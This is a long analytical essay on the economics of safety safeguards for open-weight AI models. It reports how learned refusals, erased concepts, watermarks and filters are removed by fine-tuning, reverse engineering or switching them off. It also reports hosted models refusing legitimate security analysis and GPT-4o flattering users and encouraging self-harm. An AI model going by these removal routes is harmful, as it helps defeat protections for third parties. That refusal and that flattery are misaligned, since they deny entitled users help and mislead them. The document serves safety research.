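In their documents, model developers leave system-level safeguards to deployers. Meta writes in its Llama 4 model card, quoted by ConductAtlas, that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and that developers should add protections such as its guard model, Llama Guard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* similarly warns that in some contexts "developers and enterprises will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections on OpenAI's own services. Black Forest Labs supplies filters and requires their use in the licences for its most capable open-weight models. But two of the smallest FLUX.2 models, which suit home computers best, are under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't require filters.

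This division of labour makes sense for a travel agency, but at home the person expected to add the safeguard is the one it would restrain. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation during deployment could nearly eliminate FLUX.2's remaining vulnerabilities, but this last layer is the most likely to be missing on a home computer.

### Why hosts usually keep safeguards

A hosting company has an address, assets and records, so victims can sue it and regulators can find it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard result from the economics of accident law, that whoever bears a loss invests in preventing it, while a party that doesn't bear it tends to invest too little. The book notes that no jurisdiction has yet deliberately decided who is liable for failures at each stage of an AI system. Hosts therefore face an uncertain risk of liability,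 which is probably enough to make large companies careful.

Reputation matters to hosts for similar reasons. A scandal over fake nudes can drive away business customers who only use the service to summarise contracts. Payment firms can do more immediate damage by cutting off a host, because a website that can't take card payments loses most of its income at once. Hosts also pay less per request for a guard than a home user would.

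A low-price host has weaker reasons to run a guard. Any company with enough processors can serve the same open weights, so hosts compete largely on price, and a guard costs about the same per word whether the model it checks is expensive or cheap. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute that a long hacking exercise of 100 million tokens costs, at advertised prices, roughly $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. If checking all that text cost a hypothetical 50 cents, it would add less than 1% to the first bill and 42% to the second. A small host that sells only to software firms, in a country with little enforcement, could well drop the guard and make safeguards its customers' responsibility by contract.

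### A rule for removal

A local user's choice comes down to a comparison. The user removes a safeguard when

$$c + v > r + b + s.$$

The left side is what the user gains by removing the safeguard. The runtime cost $c$ is the time, memory and electricity the safeguard uses, and $v$ is the value to the user of what it blocks, whether correctly or by mistake. On the right, $r$ is the removal cost, $b$ is the user's own benefit from keeping the safeguard, and $s$ is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty.

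As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone generates 500 images a week and a filter takes 0.1 seconds to check each one. The filter wrongly blocks 2% of them, and each time the user takes 35 seconds to notice, reword the prompt and try again.

$$c = 500 \times 0.1\ \text{s} = 50\ \text{s per week}$$

$$v = 500 \times 0.02 \times 35\ \text{s} = 350\ \text{s per week}$$

Removing the filter saves the user 400 seconds a week, 50 from checking and 350 from false blocks. If an engineer made the check instantaneous, removing the filter would still save 350 seconds, so the user's decision would change only if the right side of the rule came to between 350 and 400 seconds a week. Halving the false blocks would save 175 seconds, three and a half times as much as eliminating the checking time.

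The user spends $r$ once, but the other terms recur every week, so a fair comparison spreads $r$ over the weeks of use. If removal took ten minutes and the user had no reason to keep the filter, the user would recover that time in 1.5 weeks. If the filter ran instantly, this would take 1.7 weeks, a difference a regular user would hardly notice.

If the false-block rate were below about 0.3%, checking would take more of this user's time than the false blocks would. Safety guidance might add two or three seconds per image on a home graphics card, or 1,000 to 1,500 seconds a week, which is far more than the 350 seconds. But machine time matters less than human time, because the user can do something else while the images generate but has to deal with a false block.

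The example also leaves out requests that the filter correctly blocks. For a user who wants what the filter stops, $v$ can be far larger than any delay. That user may have good intentions. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial hosted models, but the models refused requests that contained real attack commands. As Commey recounts, the team finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines, processing more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. A faster filter would not have helped them. Hugging Face still recommended that hosted services keep their safeguards, and that security teams have a model of their own ready.

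No term in the rule stands for harm to others. Call that harm $h$. A fine only moves money from the user to the state, so for society as a whole, removal does more harm than good when

$$c + v < r + b + h.$$

The user considers $s$ where society would consider $h$. The user's choice would match the public interest if $s$ equalled $h$. But $s$ is close to zero on a private computer, even if a licence forbids removing the safeguard, because nobody sees the removal.

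American owners of diesel pickup trucks have faced a similar choice about emission controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that owners and repair shops removed the controls from more than 550,000 trucks in a decade. That is about 15% of the diesel trucks that originally had them, counting only cases the agency had investigated. Some people wanted to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls, which corresponds to $c$. Others wanted better fuel economy, more power or a customised truck, which is a mixture of $c$ and $v$. The removals exposed everyone to extra nitrogen oxides, as much as 9 million additional legal trucks would emit.

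An individual who removed a truck's emissions controls risked a civil penalty of up to $4,819, but federal enforcement focused on the makers and sellers of removal kits. If one owner in a hundred had paid the maximum, the expected penalty would have been under $50. The US Justice Department has since stopped bringing criminal cases over such removals, according to Newswav's *DOJ ends its crackdown on drivers who remove diesel emissions controls*, although civil penalties remain. The comparison supports the idea that a large minority will remove a protection that mainly benefits others. It can't be used to estimate the rate for AI, because removing truck hardware takes money and work, while turning off a filter may take neither.

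### What an alignment tax leaves out

"Alignment tax" is AI researchers' term for the additional cost of aligning an AI system, which roughly means getting it to do what people intend. *Jan Leike on three kinds of alignment taxes* quotes Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team at the time, distinguishing three kinds. A performance tax is the ability a model loses through alignment work, a development tax is the money and effort the work takes, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready. When a model is released openly, the developer bears the development and time-to-deployment taxes, while anyone who runs the model bears the performance tax.

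Leike suggests measuring the performance tax by how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to do as well as before. If a share $q$ of tasks needs $k$ times the usual compute, the tax is

$$q(k-1).$$

Doubling the compute on every task is a tax of 100%. Leike put the tax for using four times the compute on a tenth of tasks at 40%, but a reader corrected this to 30%, because only three-quarters of the compute used on those tasks is extra.

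This measure works for safety guidance, where the burden is extra computation. It works badly for filters, because no amount of computation will get a blocked picture past the filter. For the 500 images, it would include the 50 seconds of checking but not the 350 seconds of lost work. An EA Forum topic page credits the AI researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between getting people to pay the tax and reducing it. More efficient safeguards do the second. For a home user, they reduce $c$, which may be the smaller part of the problem.

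### Economic models of shared safety work

Several economists and computer scientists have modelled how a developer and the firms that adapt its model divide the work of improving its performance or safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023) started with performance in *Fine-Tuning Games*. In their game, a developer and a specialist firm first agree how to split the revenue. The developer then improves the model, and the specialist decides whether to improve it further for a particular market. Some specialists improve the model, some sell it unchanged, and some don't take part.

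Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, added safety and a regulator. In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to a level $x_0$ and the specialist raises it to $x_1$. Revenue grows in proportion to $x_1$, and each party's cost grows with the square of what it adds. With an equal split of revenue and all other parameters set to 1, the profits are

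$$\text{developer: } \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - x_0^2 \qquad \text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}x_1 - (x_1 - x_0)^2.$$

Without regulation, each party adds 0.25, so safety reaches 0.5 and each earns 0.1875. If a regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing, because the specialist will comply alone and still make a tiny profit. Safety falls to 0.49, while the developer's profit rises to 0.245. Laufer and colleagues call this backfiring, and prove that in this version of the game some weak rule backfires whenever both parties receive a share of the revenue.

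Rules that apply to both parties can produce a better result. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each party earns 0.25. Both would have preferred this outcome from the start, but without a rule neither could trust the other to make the extra effort.

Tsoy's model has several competing firms that buy access to one provider's language model, and it does not produce the backfiring effect, so that result depends on how one sets up the game. Each firm loses money when the model misbehaves, and can reduce the losses by training it on more safety data. If the provider's data is worth $n$ to the firm, the firm chooses its own amount $k$ to minimise

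$$\frac{AL}{(k+n)^{\beta}} + \lambda k.$$

Here $L$ is the size of the losses that more data could reduce, $A$ is how strongly such costs affect the firm's profit, $\beta$ describes how quickly the losses shrink, and $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of data. If the firm adds any data at all, the best total is

$$k + n = \left(\frac{\beta A L}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}.$$

The total amount of safety data doesn't depend on $n$, so extra data from the provider replaces some of the firm's own, until the provider supplies more than the firm would have wanted. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the firms to invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit. The provider may invest too little because it recovers only part of the gain through access fees.

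These results depend on the firms suffering when something goes wrong. If a firm's loss $L$ is zero, it adds no safety of its own, and the product is only as safe as the provider made it. A home user who makes a fake nude is in roughly that position, because the victim bears the loss. The provider also has less incentive to make the model safe, since a developer who gives weights away usually collects no fee from home users that it could raise for a safer model. Tsoy's analysis covers hosted models and everyday errors, not open weights or catastrophic risks.

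Someone who downloads a model's weights can make it less safe, but Laufer and colleagues also assume that the specialist can only add safety, so $x_1$ can't be lower than $x_0$. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as lowering a deployer's cost of adapting a model, and openness presumably also lowers the cost of making the model less safe. An economic model of home use would have to let $x_1$ fall below $x_0$ and include users who value the AI model more when it does.

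### Users who want safeguards for themselves

Many people want safeguards on their own machines. Parents don't want a chatbot to discuss self-harm with their children, schools have similar worries, and a bank doesn't want its assistant to give customers illegal advice. For them $b$ is large, so they keep the safeguard even if it's slow. OpenAI recommends its gpt-oss-safeguard model when accurate labels with explanations matter more than speed. It worked on the release with ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* announced a community for people who use open models to protect online spaces.

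This is a good objection to any claim that everyone who downloads a model will remove its safeguards. In most of these cases, though, one person chooses the safeguard and another is restrained by it. A school's technician installs the filter and a pupil gets the false blocks, so the technician weighs a large $b$ against only a small part of $c + v$. As on a hosted service, the person the safeguard restrains doesn't control the machine.

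The people who choose to use safeguards are also mostly people who were unlikely to cause harm, and they choose them for their own purposes. A bank's filter against bad financial advice, for example, doesn't protect strangers from appearing in fake photographs. Sometimes a safeguard chosen for the user's own purposes protects other people too. A school that blocks nude images to keep pupils from seeing them also stops pupils from making fake ones of each other, but only on the school's computers.

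## Which safeguards can be switched off, and which are built in

The cost of removing a safeguard, $r$ in the rule for removal, is close to zero for a filter on a home computer. For some protections in the weights, it includes computing time, a suitable dataset and perhaps some damage to the model.

### Separability

A safeguard is separable if the model works as well without it as with it. What counts is performance on tasks that have nothing to do with the safeguard, such as writing code or drawing landscapes. Let $A$ be the model's score on these tasks with the safeguard, and $A'$ its score after someone has removed it. The loss of ability is

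$$d = \frac{A - A'}{A},$$

and a fully separable safeguard has $d \le 0$. For a filter, $d$ is zero, because the model never depended on it. For safety guidance it can be slightly negative, since at strong settings harmless pictures match their prompts less well with guidance than without.

A safeguard can come with the weight file and still be separable. For example, a model can lose its learned refusals and keep nearly all its ability. A separable safeguard can also take a lot of effort to remove, if removing it requires data that are hard to find. The table therefore lists effort and lost ability separately, with the removals that take the least effort at the top.

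| Safeguard | Where it sits | What removal takes | Ability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filter or guard model | Its own program | Almost nothing | None |
| Safety guidance | Image-generation software | Almost nothing | None, and images come faster |
| Watermark added as a separate step | Image-generation software | Almost nothing | None |
| Watermark in the decoder | Weights | Some further training | Little |
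| Learned refusal | Weights | A little further training | Little |
| Erased visual concept | Weights | Varies with the method | Varies |
| Knowledge the model never learned | Missing from the weights | Relevant data and more training | Little |

Only the first person to remove a safeguard from a model has to spend the money and effort to do it. Others can then download the modified model for almost nothing, which is how uncensored language models spread.

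Filters, guidance and added watermarks are steps in software that the local user controls. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Blanchard and colleagues considered two such steps for image generators that write slurs and other offensive words into their pictures. One rewrites the prompt, and the other reads the finished picture and covers any offensive words. They rejected both, partly because the steps add delay and wrongly restrict users, but mainly because someone who runs the model locally can skip them.

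### Erasing a concept from an image model

Users can easily skip filters and guidance, so in 2023 Gandikota and colleagues proposed erasing unwanted concepts from the weights instead. They argued that this would make the weights safe to distribute.

Their method uses two copies of the image generator. One stays frozen, and training gradually changes the other. Let $\epsilon^*$ be the frozen copy's noise prediction, $\epsilon$ the other copy's, and $c$ the concept to erase. Training moves the changing copy towards

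$$\epsilon(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon^*(z_t) - \eta\,[\epsilon^*(z_t, c) - \epsilon^*(z_t)].$$

The right-hand side is the original model's prediction, pushed away from the concept with strength $\eta$. Safety guidance makes the same kind of subtraction at every step of generating every image. Here the developer does this subtraction during 1,000 training updates, so the finished model needs no extra prediction.

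By a rough estimate, erasure uses less computation than Safe Latent Diffusion once people have made about 1,100 images with the model, which a popular model's users would do within minutes. Each update during erasure needs a partly finished picture, which takes about 25 steps on average if the stopping points are spread evenly over 50 steps. Each step takes two passes through the network, and comparing the copies and adjusting the weights takes the equivalent of about five more. An update therefore uses about 55 passes, and the full 1,000 updates use about 55,000. Safe Latent Diffusion adds 50 passes to every image.

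A developer can also remove unwanted images before training. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which took 150,000 graphics-processor hours to train. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 risky prompts through the new model, and a nudity detector found exposed body parts in 417 of the pictures, against 796 for version 1.4. That is a fairly modest improvement for so much computation, but most of those hours would have gone into training the model anyway. A developer who discovers the problem after training has to repeat the whole run.

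Later researchers found that users could often recover erased concepts, so erasure was less permanent than Gandikota and colleagues had hoped. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) has a section on these attacks and the defences against them.

Erasure can also be incomplete before anyone attacks it. *Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 2.1, using real users' prompts that were especially likely to produce nudity and then adversarial versions of those prompts. The figures are the share of pictures in which a detector found nudity.

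| Method | In the weights? | Users' prompts | Adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | – | 61.5% | – |
| Erasure by Gandikota and colleagues | Yes | 45% | 71% |
| MACE | Yes | 5% | 11% |
| RECE | Yes | 2% | 3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | No | 3.5% | 9% |
| Concept Corrector | No | 4% | 5% |

MACE and RECE, two later methods of editing the weights, show that protection built into the weights doesn't have to be weak, at least against prompts. RECE made harmless pictures match their prompts noticeably less well, while MACE did little damage of this kind. The comparison doesn't cover what happens when someone retrains the edited models.

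Concept Corrector checks a forecast of the finished picture at two points during generation and, if it finds something unwanted, replaces that part in the remaining steps. An image took 2.81 seconds without it, 4.26 seconds with small detectors and 8.48 seconds with a large general-purpose one. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that their design "allows malicious users with code access to potentially bypass our method". They recommend it for commercial services, where retraining a model is often impractical and a failure can bring fines.

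Erasure covers only what the developer anticipated. Kumar and colleagues found that methods designed to keep nudity or violence out of pictures did not reliably keep out offensive words, and that they garbled harmless words almost as much as offensive ones. Erasure can also affect things the developer did not mean to change. When Gandikota and colleagues changed the parts of the network that respond to any prompt, removing Van Gogh's style altered the styles of other artists. Changing only the parts that link words to the picture avoided most of this, but then the erasure worked only when the prompt named Van Gogh.

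### From every run to one training run

Watermarks are the simplest example of how building in a safeguard changes the amount of computation it needs. Stable Signature builds its watermark into the decoder, which an image generator needs to produce any picture. This changes the decoder's weights but not how many calculations it performs, so watermarking adds no computation when a picture is generated, and there is no separate step to leave out.

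Suppose a built-in safeguard costs $F$ once, and the equivalent add-on costs $f$ per run. Over $N$ runs the add-on costs $fN$, so building the safeguard in is cheaper when

$$N > \frac{F}{f}.$$

Stable Signature's retraining took about a minute, and the add-on watermarks in the same comparison took 0.11 to 0.45 seconds per image. On similar hardware, an add-on watermark would take more total time than the retraining after roughly 130 to 550 images.

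Building a safeguard in also shifts the burden from the people who run the model, who would have borne $fN$ between them, to the developer, who bears $F$. In the removal rule, a built-in safeguard has a runtime cost $c$ of about zero and a higher removal cost $r$, so a user who only minded the delay has no reason to remove it. But $v$, the value of what the safeguard blocks, stays the same.

Even a mark built into the decoder can be removed, as Hu and colleagues showed by removing Stable Signature's mark without spoiling the images. Building the mark in still has an advantage, for text as well as images. Casper and colleagues point out that some text watermarks depend on special software for choosing the next word, which users can disable, while marks in the weights are harder to tamper with. That difference matters for laws that require AI-made content to carry a mark.

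### Learned refusal and attempts to harden it

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach refusal, and others can use it to undo refusal. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well safeguards survive this and other kinds of tampering. It covered 21 open-weight language models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened. It tried nine kinds of attack on each model, searching for the most damaging settings.

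Each model's responses to harmful requests were scored from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for a specific and convincing answer. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. This is in effect a test of separability with $d \le 0.1$. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under the most effective attack. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

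Without the limit on lost ability, the settings that maximised harmfulness cut one 8-billion-parameter model's exam score from 59% to 18%. Such a model may comply with every request but still be of little help to a criminal.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to preserve a model's safeguards when someone fine-tunes it. Hossain and colleagues applied seven such methods to three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. Two of the methods reduced the Llama models' exam scores from between 38% and 46% to under 10%, about what guessing would achieve, and attackers could still make the models harmful. Another method, SDD, is designed to make a model lose its general ability when someone trains it on harmful material, which would make refusal inseparable from that ability. But attackers found settings that left the ability intact, and on two of the three models the average harmfulness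 after malicious attacks was within 0.04 of that of the undefended model.

The most promising method was TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks. Under the worst attack, a TAR model published by its creators scored 0.12 lower than the undefended version. But before any attack, it scored about 18% on the exam, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of the drop came from ignoring the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. The protection makes such a model less capable, rather than slower, for everyone who uses it for ordinary work.

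Results were better against a deliberately weak attack that used few harmful examples. After some tuning, a method called Booster reduced one model's harmfulness following this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Tamper-resistant training may therefore be more useful against accidents than against determined attackers. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a firm that adapts a model to its own documents can accidentally remove part of a safeguard.

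Claims that a defence is durable need independent testing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defence often report that it withstands hostile fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams test these defences, the best withstand several hundred training steps.

### Knowledge the model never learned

If a model's training data left out a subject, an attacker has to teach the model that subject, not just get it to answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea with hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, using the full text for one model and filtered versions for the others. To measure the result safely, they used public exam questions about related but harmless biology.

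The filter has two stages, like the classifiers that guard hosted models. A keyword list cleared about 92% of the documents, and a small classifier checked the rest. The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword list had flagged. This removed 8.4% of the main training set, including many harmless documents.

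The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the biology test, and their scores on general tests did not suffer. The team then fine-tuned them on up to 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

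These figures are impressive compared with learned refusal, but 305 million tokens is only about 0.06% of the model's training data. O'Brien and colleagues say that this isn't very much, and that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. They place more hope in the difficulty of finding the right text. The research collection they used is part of a set of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection would probably take more expertise.

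*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an attacker who already has suitable data could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter with under $100 of computing. The developer's filtering run used 80 H100 processors for about a day and a half. At the paper's assumed price of $4 an hour per H100, that run would cost about $11,500, over a hundred times what the attacker would spend on computing.

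Their own experiments used models that read protein sequences instead of sentences. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. The largest model recovered its ability to predict viral sequences after 12 to 20 hours on one H100, which cost $47 to $79. Fine-tuning slightly reduced performance on other proteins, but in the 650-million-parameter model this loss was less than a tenth of the viral ability regained. Even this safeguard was therefore nearly separable from the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues rely on scarce data for protection, but these sequences came from a public database.

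Other recent work tries to make recovery harder. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) remove individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. An unfiltered model could match their largest filtered model on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the training computation, compared with about one-thirtieth when they removed whole documents. The filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model must know a subject to recognise what it should decline.

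In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also use medicine, but they use the removed documents in training. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step uses these documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needs to bring a model back to the level of one trained on all the documents. The results below are for models with about 1 billion parameters.

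| Safeguard | Medical text needed | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| The same, plus unlearning after training | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering documents, plus suppression during training | 2.09 million | 20 |

The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model to 20 in the largest, which is encouraging. But the 2.09 million tokens needed for recovery are only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. At the common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, recovery would take about $1.3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, or less than a minute on one H100.

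This figure is far smaller than the 305 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two measure different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting the style and vocabulary of medical articles, but it needs more training to answer questions correctly. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack well past the recovery point, the suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the one with filtered documents alone. Their models are also far smaller than the leading open-weight ones, and nobody has shown that the twentyfold advantage continues to grow at the larger scale.

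Filtering works better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can pick up rudeness or a willingness to help with crime from almost anywhere. The details of the filter also matter. Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss.

### The FLUX.2 evaluation

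Black Forest Labs commissioned Cinder to test its FLUX.2 image models. Cinder used about 3,800 prompts for sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. Some prompts were for new images and others for edits to existing ones, and many were worded to hide their purpose. Human reviewers then classified the results.

The five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth of the vulnerabilities of other popular open-weight models. Fine-tuning cut the number of successful prompts by 77 to 98%, so for every 100 that worked against an earlier version, between 2 and 23 would work against the released one. The company's chart gives each model's failure rate relative to the worst model in the test, so a deployer can't use it to estimate how often a model will fail. Built-in protection matters most in the smallest models, which Black Forest Labs expects people to run at home most often, and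 these had the fewest vulnerabilities.

The evaluation is good evidence about people who use FLUX.2 as released, but weak evidence about people who retrain it, because it did not directly test modified models. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the expertise, data and computing power an attacker would need. This is plausible, especially for the filtered data, but the results for language models are a reason not to assume it. Scarcity of data is also a weaker defence here than in hazardous biology, because legal adult images are common.

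### What building a safeguard in cannot do

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same for its larger gpt-oss model, which has over 3 million downloads a month, according to Casper and colleagues. If a built-in safeguard has a gap, the gap remains in every existing copy.

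Built-in safeguards also treat all users alike. A model that never learned about dangerous viruses can't share that knowledge with anyone, including vaccine researchers. A company that hosts a model can make exceptions. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that it could run a model without the hazardous knowledge and give trusted customers access to a database that contains it. Maiwald and colleagues describe a way to train a model so that the hazardous knowledge is concentrated in a small part of the network. The developer can then delete that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users. A developer who releases a model openly has to choose one version for everybody, which is especially hard in computer security, where attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

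Finally, a model can use information it never learned if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and tested their models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well with the passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the passage, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) raises the same problem for models that can search the internet.

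O'Brien and colleagues argue that if a search tool can find the dangerous information filtered from a model's training data, a person could use the tool directly, so the model offers limited extra help. But experts are better than novices at finding and using technical material, and a model trained on the subject might have the same advantage over one that wasn't. If so, filtering would still limit what a model with internet access can do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

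## Evidence from image-model communities

Stable Diffusion is the best-documented example of an open-weight model released with a removable filter. Stability AI published the weights on 22 August 2022, together with a program that checked each finished picture for sexual content. Researchers and journalists have since gathered much evidence about how people use the model and its successors, but very little about the filter itself.

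### The 2022 filter

Stability AI first released Stable Diffusion to researchers, and released it to everyone 12 days after announcing that step. *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter* (Rando, Paleka and colleagues, 2022) traced the filter to a code change made three days before the public release. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* described the filter as a way to "remove outputs that may not be desired by the model user", and said it was on by default and its settings could be "readily adjusted". By that description, the filter served the person who ran it by sparing them nudity they hadn't asked for. This benefit to the user is $b$ in the rule for removal, and it was zero for someone who wanted such pictures.

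The filter relied on CLIP, an OpenAI model that converts pictures and text into lists of numbers called embeddings. A picture and a caption that fits it get similar embeddings. The developers stored the embeddings of 17 unwanted concepts, and the filter compared every finished picture with all of them. If $x$ is the picture's embedding and $c_i$ is the embedding of concept $i$, their similarity is

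$$\text{sim}(x, c_i) = \frac{x \cdot c_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The filter blacked out the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold $t_i$. There were also three "special care" concepts. When a picture came close to one of them, the filter lowered all 17 thresholds, so a weaker resemblance was enough to block it.

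The developers published the embeddings but not the words behind them, which they said was meant to limit users' exposure to explicit content. Rando and colleagues recovered the words by computing embeddings for a long list of likely terms and looking for matches. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and near-perfect ones for the other two. All 17 concerned nudity or sex, and the three special care concepts were depictions of children.

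No concept on the list covered violence or gore, so the filter let both through, including violent pictures of children. The special care concepts did not block these because they only tightened the check for sexual content. The filter also did not restrict realistic pictures of real people. It missed some sexual pictures too, because an embedding summarises the whole picture, and explicit content in one part of a busy scene could leave the picture's score below the threshold. With one prompt of this kind, about half the pictures evaded the filter.

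There is less evidence on false blocks. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the filter blocked 8 of 15 attempts. It blocked none when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penelope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP apparently places pictures of Trump close to one of the forbidden concepts, which a user could not have predicted. This rate comes from one unusual prompt that they found by chance, so it can't be used to estimate how often the filter blocked ordinary requests. Schramowski and colleagues left the filter out of their experiments because of its "high false positive rate", although they thought it good enough for warning users.

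The filter examined only finished pictures, so a false block also wasted all the computation used to make the picture. In *The unsafe image filter is trash*, WildZooGuy, a user of a hosted demo, complained about this waste and said that questionable images still got through.

### How home software treated the filter

Within days of Stable Diffusion's release, people knew how to switch off its filter. Baio (2022) described it that week as "easily disabled" in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art*. He also reported that Reddit had banned three forums dedicated to sexual Stable Diffusion images two days after the release, presumably because of a flood of fake celebrity nudes.

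Some users had surely removed the filter by the second day, but the bans do not prove that large numbers had. The researchers' version had circulated without a filter until three days before the release, and the filter missed some sexual pictures. The date of the first published instructions for removing the filter is also uncertain.

Before long, many home users had nothing to remove, because the maker of their interface software had already decided for them. One of the most popular programs, a web interface by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111, first appeared on the day of the public release. By December 2022 it offered the filter as an option that was off by default. On 10 December the developer deleted the option. The note on the change, AUTOMATIC (2022), in *remove NSFW filter and its dependency*, told anyone who still wanted the filter to look for it among the program's extensions.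 ("NSFW", for "not safe for work", is internet shorthand for sexual or otherwise explicit material.)

The "dependency" in the note was a separate software package that users had to install for the filter to work. The note doesn't mention censorship or speed, so the motive may only have been tidiness. The same change let extensions process finished pictures, so users who wanted a filter could still add one. But people who installed the program after that day got no filter and may never have known that one existed, so it would be misleading to count them among those who removed a safeguard.

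The developers of InvokeAI, another interface for home use, kept the filter as a setting that users could turn on or off. Their documentation page *Invisible Watermark and the NSFW Checker* gives one of the few measurements of the filter's overhead on a home computer. The filter added about a second per image, which the team thought users would generally not notice. It also took 1.2 GB of graphics memory on top of the 3.4 GB that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed, an increase of 35%. It would not run on cards with less than 6 GB, and on larger cards it reduced the maximum image size. Owners of 4 GB cards could run the model but had to leave the filter off because of its memory use.

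The InvokeAI team preferred the name "NSFW Checker" to "safety checker" because the program sometimes flagged innocent pictures and often missed violent ones. They still saw reasons to use it, since some users didn't want to see sexual images that the model produced unprompted, and running a public server without a filter might be illegal in some places.

There is no known figure for the share of Stable Diffusion users who removed the filter or ran the model without it. The programs work offline, and users didn't have to report their settings. The nearest thing to usage data is one developer's impression of a single program, InvokeAI. In the code discussion *feat: nsfw/watermark updates*, the developer remarked that the filter and the watermark had real uses "even if they aren't used all that frequently".

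Some hobbyists, like a hosting company, accepted a noticeable overhead to run a filter that restricted other people's use. In the AI Horde, volunteers lend their graphics cards to strangers who want to generate images. Its founder, who writes as dbzer0, announced in *NSFW filter is back!* that the filter had returned after an update to the volunteers' software dropped it. The filter needed extra memory, and volunteers whose machines crashed were told to take on less work or unload another model. The founder also spent weeks on blocking attempts to generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and described a purpose-built filter in *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*.

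Most surviving user complaints are about what the filter blocked. In a thread called *Remove censorship*, a user of a hosted Stable Diffusion page objected that it wouldn't produce even a harmless picture of someone in a swimsuit. The reply was that the page would not exist without the filter. Somebody then pointed out that other pages on the same site had no filter, and another user had already made a private copy. A few forum posts can't show what most users thought, and people who are content with a filter seldom write about it.

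### Stable Diffusion 2 and the filtered training data

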